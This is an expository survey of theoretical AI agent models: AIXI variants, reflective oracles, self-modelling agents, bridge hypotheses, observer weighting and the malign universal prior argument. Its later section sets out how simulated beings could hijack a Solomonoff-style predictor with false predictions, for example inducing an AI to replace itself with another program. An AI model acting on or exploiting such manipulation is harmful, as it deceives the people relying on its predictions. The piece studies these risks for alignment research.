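Wyeth and Hutter's test uses a very simple environment with two actions, 0 and 1, where the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI has a hypothesis for this copying rule. If that hypothesis has a weight of 1/1024, AIXI's mixture gives the correct series of percepts a probability of at least 1/1024, however long the series and whatever the actions. But Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's mixture gives to the correct percepts falls to zero. They adapt the proof from work on prediction by Tor Lattimore,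 Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane.

Unlike the copying rule, a joint hypothesis also has to predict the actions. If it models the actions as coin flips, the probability it assigns to the history halves with every action. Hypotheses that predict the actions better can then outweigh it, even if they predict percepts worse. When the action sequence is computable, some hypothesis predicts both correctly, so the adversary's sequence has to be uncomputable.

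*Normalization* rescales the semimeasure's probabilities for the next percept so they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalized mixture learns to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever the actions are, as long as the percepts never stop.

On the adversary's sequence, the normalized probability of the correct percept tends to 1, so the wrong percept's probability must become negligible compared with the correct one's. Together, the two results imply that the original mixture assigns the missing probability to no percept at all. At some step, it might assign 0.60 to the correct percept, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to no percept. Normalizing divides by 0.61, which raises the correct percept's probability to 98%. If we read the missing probability as death, the original mixture repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to the agent dying, in a world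 that only copies the agent's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the adversary's actions, so the copying environment doesn't prove that joint AIXI fails in practice. The result about normalization doesn't prove that it acts well either, because predicting the outcomes of someone else's actions is only part of choosing good actions.

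One proposed variant turns each joint hypothesis into an environment before mixing. Its weights depend only on how well each hypothesis predicts the percepts. The new mixture gives any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so it can handle the copying environment. However, the agent's own errors near a magnet would no longer count as evidence for anything.

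### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

AIXI also cannot accurately model a game in which its opponent is another AIXI, a related problem that Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) point out in *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*.

The reason lies in Solomonoff induction. As Fallenstein and colleagues explain, the inductor has to predict the next bit using every program, including some that run forever. To avoid getting stuck on those, it needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that determines whether a program will ever stop. But a halting oracle works only for ordinary programs, which don't use an oracle, so it doesn't work for the inductor. A stronger oracle could handle the inductor, but an inductor that used the stronger oracle would have the same problem.

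No oracle that always gives a definite answer can correctly predict every program that can query it, because a program could ask the oracle what it was about to do and then do the opposite.

A *reflective oracle* escapes by giving random answers in certain cases. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, define it for machines that can flip coins and can consult the same oracle. A query $(T, x, p)$ asks whether machine $T$, given input $x$, outputs 1 with a probability greater than $p$. The oracle follows these rules:

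- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the oracle answers no.
- Otherwise, it may answer yes, no or at random.

The last rule applies when the probability is exactly $p$, and it can also apply when $T$ might run forever without an output.

### A machine that does the opposite

Leike and colleagues give the example of a machine $T$ that asks the oracle whether $T$ itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. $T$ outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. Then $T$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

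| $q$ | Probability that $T$ outputs 1 | What the rules require | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | above 1/2 | always yes, so $q=1$ | no |
| above 1/2 | below 1/2 | always no, so $q=0$ | no |
| exactly 1/2 | exactly 1/2 | any answer | yes |

So every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If the query used a probability of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would give $q = 0.7$.

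We can also build an obedient machine, which asks the first question and outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. In this case the rules allow $q$ to be 0, 1/2 or 1. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and two of them can give opposite answers about the same machine.

The proof that at least one such oracle exists treats an oracle as an infinite list of probabilities, one for each query. Any list determines how the machines behave, and their behavior determines which lists follow the rules. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some list follows the rules for the behavior it produces.

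Leike and colleagues also show how a program can approximate such a list. At stage $k$, the program gives each of the first $k$ queries a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-k}$, then runs the machines for $k$ steps to check for violations. If it can't extend a partial list, it backtracks. Its answer to any query eventually settles, although the program cannot determine when. They also prove that no machine can use reflective oracles to decide whether programs halt, because the random answers hide the necessary information.

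An agent can use yes-or-no queries to measure a probability. It first asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1024. This works even for a machine that never outputs anything, because the oracle in effect assigns the machine's missing probability to the possible outputs. Every hypothesis therefore becomes an ordinary probability distribution.

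### Agents that can predict each other

Reflective oracles solve an old problem in game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly and learn about each other by Bayes's rule. They proved that if each player starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others really use, the players approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. The condition on the players' starting beliefs, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because the set of strategies the players consider must also contain the best responses to beliefs about that set.

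Leike and colleagues give a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player can cooperate or defect in every round. Their example starts with the set of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies its opponent is using, its best response is also in the set. But if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the set.

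"A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" defines the set of all environments that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute. It proves that a Bayesian mixture of these environments is also in the set, and that a machine with the oracle can compute the best policy for the mixture. The set therefore includes environments that contain other agents of the same kind.

The second part of this proof needs a way to compare two actions whose values may be exactly equal. An agent that calculates the values to more and more decimal places could never confirm a tie. Instead, it constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

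$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(\text{first action}) - V(\text{second action}) + 1\big)$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. For values of 0.7 and 0.5 the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly one half. The oracle may then answer at random, which does no harm.

These random answers matter in *matching pennies*, where each of two players shows one side of a coin. One player wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both players choose at random, but a rational player has a reason to randomize only when both sides have exactly the same value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that Bayesian players who know the game approach an equilibrium, and that they show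 each side about half the time if they care mainly about immediate rewards. It adds that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved this result.

An earlier theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. If we shift the payoffs by small random real numbers, exact ties almost never occur, and rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their framework doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued shifts, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. The equilibrium therefore requires payoffs that the machines can represent.

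If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always shows heads. The second player loses two rounds out of three and could win two by switching to tails. But each player's prior gives a high probability that any deviation will lead to zero reward forever, so neither experiments.

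*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent in a computable game does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best response tends to 1. This result covers only the histories that the agents actually produce, and they may not learn what would have happened in other histories.

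Wyeth and colleagues also question the assumption that all the players use the same reflective oracle. If one player's oracle always answers yes about the obedient machine and another's always answers no, the players will make opposite predictions about it. They find a common oracle hard to justify for unrelated players, but more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and perhaps for members of a shared culture.

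With a reflective oracle, AIXI can model a copy of itself across the table, but its hypotheses still don't predict its own actions, so it would take the coin too.

### An agent that forecasts its own choices

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, would not always take it. This agent has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, and a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which serves as its model of itself. For each available action, it calculates the reward it would expect if it took that action now and then behaved as $\zeta$ predicts. It chooses the action with the highest result:

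$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(ha)$$

Unlike AIXI, this agent optimizes only its present action and predicts its later ones. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to practical systems that reduce the computation needed for planning by training a model to imitate search results. They also suggest that people plan similarly, since we don't know exactly which strategy we will follow.

If the robot has met the magnet several times, its self-model may have learned to expect ten bad choices after each encounter. With the same payoffs as before, the agents then expect these rewards:

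| Agent | Take the coin | Stay away |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, with or without a reflective oracle | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 |
| joint AIXI | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 |
| Self-AIXI | 1 + 0 = 1 | 10 |

Self-AIXI stays away from magnets. Wyeth and colleagues note that if a machine with the oracle can compute a policy, it can also compute any computable modification of that policy. So if it can compute Self-AIXI, it can also compute a version of Self-AIXI that errs near magnets, and the self-model can learn to expect those errors. But the robot first has to make the errors and recover from them.

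An inaccurate self-model can also lead an agent to settle for less reward. Suppose Self-AIXI can stay in a corridor for a reward of 0.3, or enter a room where it can pick up a coin worth 1. Its self-model assigns only a 10% chance to picking up the coin if it enters, so it values entering at 0.1 and stays in the corridor. If it did enter, it would pick up the coin, because that would then be the best immediate action. Because it never enters, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

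Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy is in the set of policies the agent considers, without giving a set for which this is true. They also assumed that the agent would act sensibly after histories it would never produce. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set that satisfies the first assumption. They didn't address the second, and noted that nobody had shown it to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

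*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with some small probability in each cycle. In the corridor, the agent then occasionally enters the room and sees itself pick up the coin. Once its estimate rises above 30%, it enters by choice. Kim and Lee prove that the agent's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible if it explores rarely enough. They still assume the grain of truth, which requires the real environment and the agent's own policy to be among its hypotheses.

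### Predicting only the reward to come

AIQI, the main agent in Kim and Lee's paper, models neither the environment nor its own policy. For each action, it predicts only the total reward that will follow if it takes that action and then continues to behave as it does. Later rewards count for less in this total. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but occasionally takes a random one.

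AIQI can check a prediction only after the rewards have arrived, so it records the reward totals at intervals long enough for each total to be complete. Kim and Lee give conditions under which AIQI comes within a chosen margin of the best policy. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before and the margin is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that meets these conditions can look 66 steps ahead, round its totals down to the nearest thousandth and take a random action once in a thousand steps.

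Unlike AIXI, AIQI needs beliefs about its future behavior, because its future reward depends on its later choices. Its hypotheses must therefore include the correct predictions, even though those predictions depend on what AIQI does. Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to ensure this. So an agent can face the problem of self-reference without an explicit model of itself or its environment.

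AIQI could also learn to avoid the magnet. It would sometimes take the coin at random, and its record would then contain low totals after that choice. But its predictions depend on whose behavior the record contains. If AIQI learns from another agent's history, it may choose actions that led to high totals only because of what the other agent did next. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail in this way in some settings where AIXI would succeed.

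### Beliefs about universes

Self-AIXI treats its policy and its environment as independent, so learning about itself doesn't help it learn about other agents. Joint AIXI can learn about others from what it learns about itself, but its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its actions. A reflective oracle can remove this obstacle. If the hypotheses are oracle machines that generate actions and percepts together, a machine of the same kind can also compute the agent's policy. If the environment is computable too, one of the hypotheses generates the real history. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that there is then no reason to treat the agent's actions as if an adversary chose them.

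Alexander Meulemans and colleagues develop this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They use the word *universe* for a hypothesis that combines the agent's policy with its environment, which may include other agents. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about which universe it is in and uses them to predict its own actions as well as its percepts.

The universal prior makes such an agent expect other agents to resemble it. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes only about 1,000, plus a short instruction to run the program twice. The prior therefore gives a universe with two copies roughly $2^{1000}$ times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated agents. There are vastly more universes with unrelated agents, but Meulemans and colleagues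 prove that, under the prior, the agent's policy and its environment always share some information.

As a result, when two copies of such an agent play the prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own cooperation as evidence that the other will cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues define a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents approach such an equilibrium if they have a grain of truth. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that meet this condition and whose hypotheses include every computable universe.

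The equilibrium is subjective because agents learn from what they do. An agent that always cooperates sees how others respond to cooperation, but its belief about what would follow a defection may come almost entirely from its prior. A false belief about an untried action could keep an agent cooperating or defecting indefinitely.

### Computation, damage and goals

None of these agents could run on a real machine, and even a program that approximates a reflective oracle cannot determine when its answers are final. Wyeth and Hutter consider unlimited computation the main limitation of AIXI with a reflective oracle, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat recursive self-improvement. An agent that can already compute whatever it needs has no obvious use for a faster program. The framework also does not cover a robot that overheats if it thinks for too long and so must decide when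 to stop.

The self-models cover physical damage only when it changes the agent's actions. Self-AIXI can learn to expect mistakes near a magnet, but its formula assumes that it always has the correct history. If the magnet changed the record of past percepts, the agent would update its beliefs on events that never happened, and its definition gives it no way to suspect this.

Reflective oracles may make death by anvil harder to represent. In AIXI's original mixture, missing probability could stand for death. The oracle assigns all of that probability to further percepts, so an agent with these hypotheses is certain that its experience will continue. It could still believe that an anvil would be followed by blank percepts and zero reward forever. But that would be a belief about continued experience, not death, and the agent could not have experienced such a future directly before the anvil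 fell.

A self-model doesn't change the agents' goals either. In the lamp room, an agent whose reward is the percept still places the photo, and a perfect self-model only lets it predict correctly that it will. Even a universe in Meulemans and colleagues' sense affects the agent's decisions only through the probabilities that universe assigns to actions and percepts. A program that generates those probabilities may simulate a lamp and a robot, but the agent has no rule for finding either of them in the program.

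## How does a hypothesis about the world connect to what the agent perceives?

A full description of the lamp room could include the position of every object in it and still contain no percepts. Whether receiving a 1 supports the description depends on which camera belongs to the agent and whether that camera turns bright light into a 1 or a 0. Until a bridge rule specifies both, the description does not assign the percept a probability, so the agent cannot apply Bayes's rule.

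AIXI's programs print percepts directly, so AIXI can test them as they stand. A world-based agent has to test each possible world $w$ together with a bridge rule $b$. If the agent only watches, its belief in the pair after percepts $e_{1:t}$ is

$$P(w,b \mid e_{1:t}) \propto P(w,b)\,P(e_{1:t} \mid w,b)$$

An agent can only test a hypothesis about the world's physics together with a bridge hypothesis, which links that physics to the agent's percepts. When the pair predicts badly, either hypothesis may be wrong, and changing either one may fix the prediction.

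### Cai and the colored tiles

Rob Bensinger illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which sees a series of colors and has to predict the next ones. Cai believes it is the black tile at the center of a nine-tile grid. Each tile is white, black or gray, and its next shade depends only on its own shade and those of its neighbors. Cai also guesses that the colors it sees arrive in groups of four, from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

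Two bridge rules fit what Cai has seen so far. The uniform rule is that black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. The uneven rule is the same except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan.

| Colors seen (south, west, north, east) | North tile under the uniform rule | North tile under the uneven rule |
|---|---|---|
| cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta | white | white |
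| cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white | white |
| cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta | black | gray |
| cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow | white | white |

With the uniform rule, the north tile must have turned black and then white again, so Cai needs several special laws about when tiles change to and from black. With the uneven rule, a gray patch moved north and then away again, and Cai needs only one law, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. The uniform rule is the simpler bridge, but the uneven rule allows simpler physics. Both combinations of rule and laws fit the colors Cai has seen so far, but they predict different colors later.

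Cai can't choose between hypotheses by judging only how simple their physics is, because a sufficiently complicated bridge can make any physics fit what Cai perceives. Bensinger imagines a universe that consists of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. If Cai judged only how simple the bridges are, it would conclude that the world is made of objects that look exactly like its percepts.

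Cai is also wrong about itself, since a single black tile could not carry out its calculations. Either the calculations happen outside the grid, or the tiles are large-scale patterns in something much finer. To predict its own behavior, Cai has to connect its colors to states of its hardware as well as to tiles. Even if it examined its circuits under a microscope and found that each transistor has a positive or negative voltage, it would still need a hypothesis about which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data.

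Bridge rules can therefore cover more than cameras. They can connect a decision to the movement of an arm, or a reading of the agent's own memory use to the physical memory chips. Such a reading is evidence that the world contains a machine with at least that much memory.

### Learning the bridge

Bensinger argues that the agent should treat bridge rules as uncertain beliefs, which he calls *bridge hypotheses*, instead of having one rule built in as an axiom. The designers are not certain how the agent's data arise from physics, so a rule they build in could be wrong, and the agent would be unable to correct it. The rule could also become wrong if the hardware changes.

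Suppose a timer lights the lamp on nine evenings out of ten, and the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that a technician has reversed the camera's output, so that a lit lamp gives a 0. The agent looks every evening and sees five 0s in a row. Each 0 has a probability of 0.9 under the reversed bridge and 0.1 under the normal one, so the odds of a reversal grow ninefold each evening, from 1:99 to about 600:1 after five evenings. An agent with a fixed, normal bridge would have to believe that the lamp had stayed dark on all five evenings, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000 if the timer works.

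The agent reached the right answer only because it trusted the timer. If it had also suspected the timer, it would have needed other evidence to tell a broken timer from a reversed camera.

A natural objection is that bridge hypotheses only move the problem, because the agent still has to find its camera in every hypothetical world, much as a diamond maximizer has to find the diamond in its model.

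Separating worlds from bridges doesn't by itself make the agent a better predictor. Suppose the agent gives each pair of a world program $q$ and a bridge program $s$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$. We can run any such pair as a single program that prints percepts, and we can treat any program that prints percepts as a world whose bridge copies its output. The mixture of pairs therefore gives every series of percepts the same probability as Solomonoff's mixture, up to a constant factor.

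The separation is still useful for goals, since a utility function can depend on $q$ and not on the output of $s$. It also lets designers choose different priors for physics and for bridges.

### The cost of locating an observer

Bridge rules also matter when people compare theories of physics. In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, Hutter (2009) worries about theories that postulate ever larger worlds. A large enough world contains everything we have observed and everything else, so a theory of such a world predicts nothing until we know where we are in it.

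His extreme example is a universe made by writing the binary numbers one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string of bits, including a complete recording of our universe. But to find that recording, we would need an address about as long as the recording.

Hutter's solution is to charge for the address. A complete theory consists of a program $q$ that prints a universe and a program $s$ that reads the universe and extracts what a particular observer sees. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, we should choose the one with the smallest total length

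$$\ell(q) + \ell(s)$$

and use it to predict what comes next.

For example, suppose a camera has recorded 1,000 bits from a lamp that flickers in a complicated but computable pattern. With lengths invented for the purpose, the comparison might look like this:

| Theory | Universe program | Observer program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all binary numbers in order | 50 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits |
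| a room with a flickering lamp | 200 bits | 40 bits | 240 bits |

The room takes four times as many bits to describe as the list of numbers, but its hypothesis is shorter overall because the camera is easy to find in the room. We could shorten the address in the list by calculating it from the lamp's pattern, but the observer program would then have to contain the theory of the lamp, and the list would just make the hypothesis 50 bits longer.

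Hutter makes a similar point about a universe that runs every possible program. To make predictions with this hypothesis, we have to specify which program generates our world, and that program is an ordinary physical theory. The full description is therefore slightly longer than the ordinary theory alone.

The same calculation applies to astronomy. In a heliocentric model, the observer program has to convert positions relative to the Sun into positions as seen from Earth. Suppose the conversion adds 150 bits. The heliocentric model is shorter overall if it saves more than 150 bits elsewhere. If it saved only 100, the geocentric model would be shorter overall despite its longer description of the planets. Hutter also penalizes each model for the observations it gets wrong, which counts heavily against the geocentric model.

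Locating an observer in an ordinary large universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so 75 bits are enough to identify the Sun. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. By comparison, he guesses that a simple program for known particle physics and gravity would take about 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Specifying our location therefore adds little to the length of a theory that doesn't put us at the center of the universe.

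Those 111 bits identify a person but don't specify what the person perceives. The observer program must also turn fields or particles into signals in an optic nerve, and Hutter doesn't say how many bits this takes. It is also unclear what the program should output. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, argues against stopping at signals from the eyes, because damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if those signals stay the same. He proposes that the program should output the state of the whole brain.

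### Weighting observers by their addresses

Hutter's rule selects one best theory. An earlier proposal by Wei Dai and Hal Finney adds up all the ways of finding an observer. It concerns *observer-moments*, which are single moments of someone's experience, written as strings of information. The weight of an observer-moment $x$ is

$$\sum_{(q,s)\,:\,U(s,\,U(q))\,=\,x} 2^{-\ell(q)-\ell(s)}$$

where $q$ again generates a universe and $s$ finds the observer-moment in it. Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, combines this universal distribution with the "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that you should regard your present moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. The combination later became known as UDASSA. In Finney's version the draw follows the weights, so you should expect to be an observer who is easy to specify.

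Finney suspected that most of our weight comes from programs that generate a universe and then search it. He estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized region of the visible universe, and that the whole search program might need fewer than 1,000. Writing out a brain state directly would take gigabytes. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on also prints every brain state eventually, but it contributes almost nothing because the program that searches its output for a particular state would have to contain that whole state.

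The formula has some strange consequences. Extra copies of an observer increase its weight, because more search programs find it. A large brain has more weight than a small one. If someone moves their mind to a computer with a thousandth of the volume, the address becomes about 10 bits longer, and the weight falls to roughly a thousandth of what it was. Finney was inclined to accept this, although it would make such a move like taking a large risk of dying.

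Finney was more troubled by the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. Specifying one branch among so many might take more bits than writing out the observer's state. In that case, a many-worlds universe would contribute almost nothing to our weight. He hoped that some structure among the branches would allow one to be specified in fewer bits, but he had no solution.

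UDASSA also doesn't determine what an observer should expect next. Suppose a machine copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow. UDASSA gives a weight to every resulting observer-moment, but has no rule for which one follows your present experience. Müller's theory starts with the probabilities of an observer's next state and doesn't locate observers in a world.

Dai later argued against the proposal himself. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, discusses Dai's objection that it gives zero probability to halting oracles, although we can't be certain that none exist. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, warns that an AI with this prior could never accept that something uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He still thought the idea might lead to a more general account of rationality.

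### Kosoy's objections

Hutter treats the bridge as a small addition to a hypothesis's length. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, think the bridge undermines the reason for using a simplicity prior. We prefer simple hypotheses partly because the laws of physics seem simple. But an agent like AIXI can't use the laws of physics as a hypothesis until it adds a bridge, and they suspect the bridge is longer than the laws.

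One result is slow learning, because connecting percepts to a random clump of dust in space takes about as many bits as connecting them to a robot's camera. The agent therefore starts out thinking it is about as likely to be the dust as the robot, and it needs data to rule out the dust and countless similar possibilities.

If errors do little harm and the agent only has to predict, a long bridge is a minor problem, because it adds to the error bound only once. With Solomonoff's method, a 1,000-bit bridge adds at most about 1,000 errors to the bound, while a camera can deliver millions of bits a second.

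An agent that has to act can need far more experience than the length of a hypothesis suggests. Kosoy and Appel give the example of a game in which the agent gets a reward only for entering the right password. A six-digit code adds about 20 bits to a hypothesis, but finding it may take a million attempts. Even in simpler settings, some known guarantees require four times as much experience when the amount to be learned doubles. The bound on errors also doesn't determine when they happen, so a rare error might come at a critical moment.

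Their next objection concerns events that are simple for the observer but physically complicated. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan the example of a towel over the camera, which turns every pixel black. The agent could then consider the hypothesis that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, when a constant of nature changes. A physicist would find this absurd, but the exception adds very little code to a hypothesis that already contains a bridge to the pixels.

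If the exception takes 20 bits, a hypothesis that includes it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the same hypothesis without it. If the exception had to describe the camera and the towel in terms of particles, it might take 500 bits, and the weight would start around $2^{-500}$ as large. Even a one-in-a-million chance can matter, because there are many such exceptions and an agent that has never seen a black screen has no evidence against them. Once the agent has seen a few harmless towels, it can rule out the exceptions that predicted something else.

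Hutter's separation of $q$ and $s$ does not remove this problem. The universe program can follow ordinary physics while the observer program contains the exception and prints normal percepts until the screen goes black and strange ones afterwards. We could penalize such bridges, but we would need a prior that gives more weight to reasonable ones.

Kosoy and Appel also object that a Cartesian agent can't use theories of its own origin. The theory of evolution explains why we exist, which counts in its favor, and it also helps us predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count an explanation of that existence in a theory's favor.

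This is less clear for an agent that gives a hypothesis less weight the longer it takes to describe where the agent is in the world. A theory that explains how a factory built the robot might allow a shorter description, such as the first machine to come off a certain production line. The theory would then gain weight because the bridge from the world to the robot's perceptions is shorter. AIXI could learn about evolution from fossils and experiments without treating its own existence as evidence, but it has no general rule that favors worlds in which something like AIXI would exist.

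Kosoy and Appel's proposal replaces the bridge rule with the *bridge transform*, a mathematical operation that determines which programs a hypothetical world runs.

### Could a simulation offer a cheaper bridge?

If the bridge to the real world is expensive, a false world with a cheaper bridge might have more weight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used this idea to argue that the universal prior is "malign", and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* is a widely cited exposition of his argument. It runs roughly as follows:

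1. People use the universal prior to predict the data from a camera, and they base important decisions on the predictions.
2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Some of these beings work out that they could influence other universes through such predictions.
3. They simulate our world and write the camera's data in a place that is easy to specify in their own universe.
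4. A program that simulates their universe and reads that place prints the same data as our camera. If it is shorter than the program for our real world, it dominates the predictions.
5. Just before an important decision, the beings write something false.

An example with invented lengths shows what the argument depends on:

| Hypothesis | Laws and starting conditions | Finding the data | Total |
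|---|---|---|---|
| our world, read through the camera | 1,000 bits | 700 bits | 1,700 bits |
| the simulators' world, read from their output | 1,000 bits | 350 + 250 bits | 1,600 bits |

The 350 bits specify where to read the simulators' output, and the 250 bits specify that they chose to imitate this camera. The total is 100 bits shorter than for the real-world hypothesis, so the agent considers the simulation $2^{100}$ times more likely than the real world. If specifying the choice of camera took 400 bits, the total would be 1,750 bits and the agent would consider the real world more likely.

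The choice might take few bits because the simulators don't care about most of the places where data could come from. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this as an "anthropic update". The simulators can take into account that someone is feeding the data into a Solomonoff predictor, whereas the predictor has no representation of running on a computer. They can ignore dust clouds and the insides of stars, but the honest hypothesis has to include the bits that distinguish a camera from all of these.

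A false prediction eventually counts against the simulators, but by then the damage may be permanent. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy gives the example of a prediction that something wonderful will happen if the AI replaces itself with a different program and something terrible will happen if it doesn't. Once the AI has replaced itself, it no longer matters that the prediction was false. The simulators could also predict that an action would lead to disaster, and if the AI therefore never took that action, no percept would refute the prediction.

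### Replies to the simulation argument

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the universal prior is uncomputable, so the simulators, who are inside a program, can't use it or simulate anyone who does. They might still reason about it approximately, as people do when they discuss this argument. It is unclear whether reasoning approximately would let them choose their targets well enough to save any bits.

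Some critics add that the simulators don't know which part of their universe a predictor would read. If they have to guess, they may lose as many bits in wasted attempts as they save by choosing important targets. The argument's defenders reply that the simulators need only find an easily specified place they can control. The dispute then depends on whether the best such place, together with the choice of target, takes fewer bits to specify than the camera, which nobody has calculated.

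*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* lists further requirements. The simulators' universe must have a short description but produce life without special instructions. Life must appear fairly early, because a very late time may take many bits to specify. The simulators must have a lot of computing power and want to use it to influence other universes.

They must also choose a moment to interfere, and specifying that moment takes bits. At most 2,047 moments can be specified in 10 bits or fewer, because there are no more than 2,047 descriptions that short. Moments with such short descriptions become rarer as time goes on, and a predictor that passes many of them without interference should consider interference less likely. But this might take many years. The post concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the universal prior probably isn't malign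 in practice.

It also quotes a version by Wei Dai that does not require a bridge that takes fewer bits. Suppose a civilization with our laws of physics builds a trillion physical replicas of our planet. Pointing to a replica takes about as many bits as pointing to the original, so the replicas together have far more weight. This version depends on such civilizations being common, but it is harder to answer by counting the bits in a single bridge.

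A commenter on the post defends a form of Solomonoff induction that limits program length and running time, as AIXI*tl* does. The usual error bound still holds if one of the programs within those limits predicts well. Another commenter replies that a small total error can include one disastrous error. The time limit also excludes any full simulation of our universe, so the best remaining program may be some other kind of clever predictor, possibly with goals of its own.

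Taking simulators seriously may not be a mistake. If simulators really outnumber us, perhaps anyone with our evidence should suspect that they are in a simulation. Then an agent that can locate itself in the world still faces the problem. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* makes this point with "zoos", real planets that aliens build to resemble Earth. An agent that reasons perfectly about where its program is running would still have to consider that it might be in a zoo.

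We could tell the agent to give more weight to places where its decisions have a larger effect, since the real Earth may influence much more of the universe than a replica built by aliens. But we would need to know in advance which parts of the universe matter. If our measure of importance were wrong, aliens could exploit it by giving their replicas control over something that only seems important. Penalizing long computations might not help either, because a program can reason about aliens without simulating them in detail.

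A commenter suggests making the honest hypothesis shorter instead. If the agent can refer to its own source code with almost no added description length, then "find the place where this program is running" becomes a short instruction, and the simulators lose much of their advantage. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so it can't use this instruction. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with access to a suitable computer might discover such hypotheses on its own, even if its designers started it with a Cartesian boundary.

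## How does an agent choose when its own program is part of the world it models?

AIXI can compare actions because its environment programs take actions as input. Soares points out that these programs have well-defined behavior even for actions AIXI never takes.

A world that contains the agent has no such input. Suppose the lamp room is a deterministic program, the robot's computer is part of the room, and the robot presses the switch. The program runs in only one way, so it has no run in which the robot doesn't press. Probabilities don't fix this. The probability that the lamp is lit, given that the robot doesn't press, is the probability of both events together divided by the probability that it doesn't press. If the robot understands its own program well enough to be certain that it will press, both of those probabilities are 0 and the ratio is undefined.

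### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program $A$ and the world is a program $U$, and each can refer to the other's code. $U$ returns 10 if $A$ returns 10, and 5 if $A$ returns 5. The agent can't feed actions into $U$, so it spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of this form:

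"If $A$ returns 5, then $U$ returns $x$, and if $A$ returns 10, then $U$ returns $y$."

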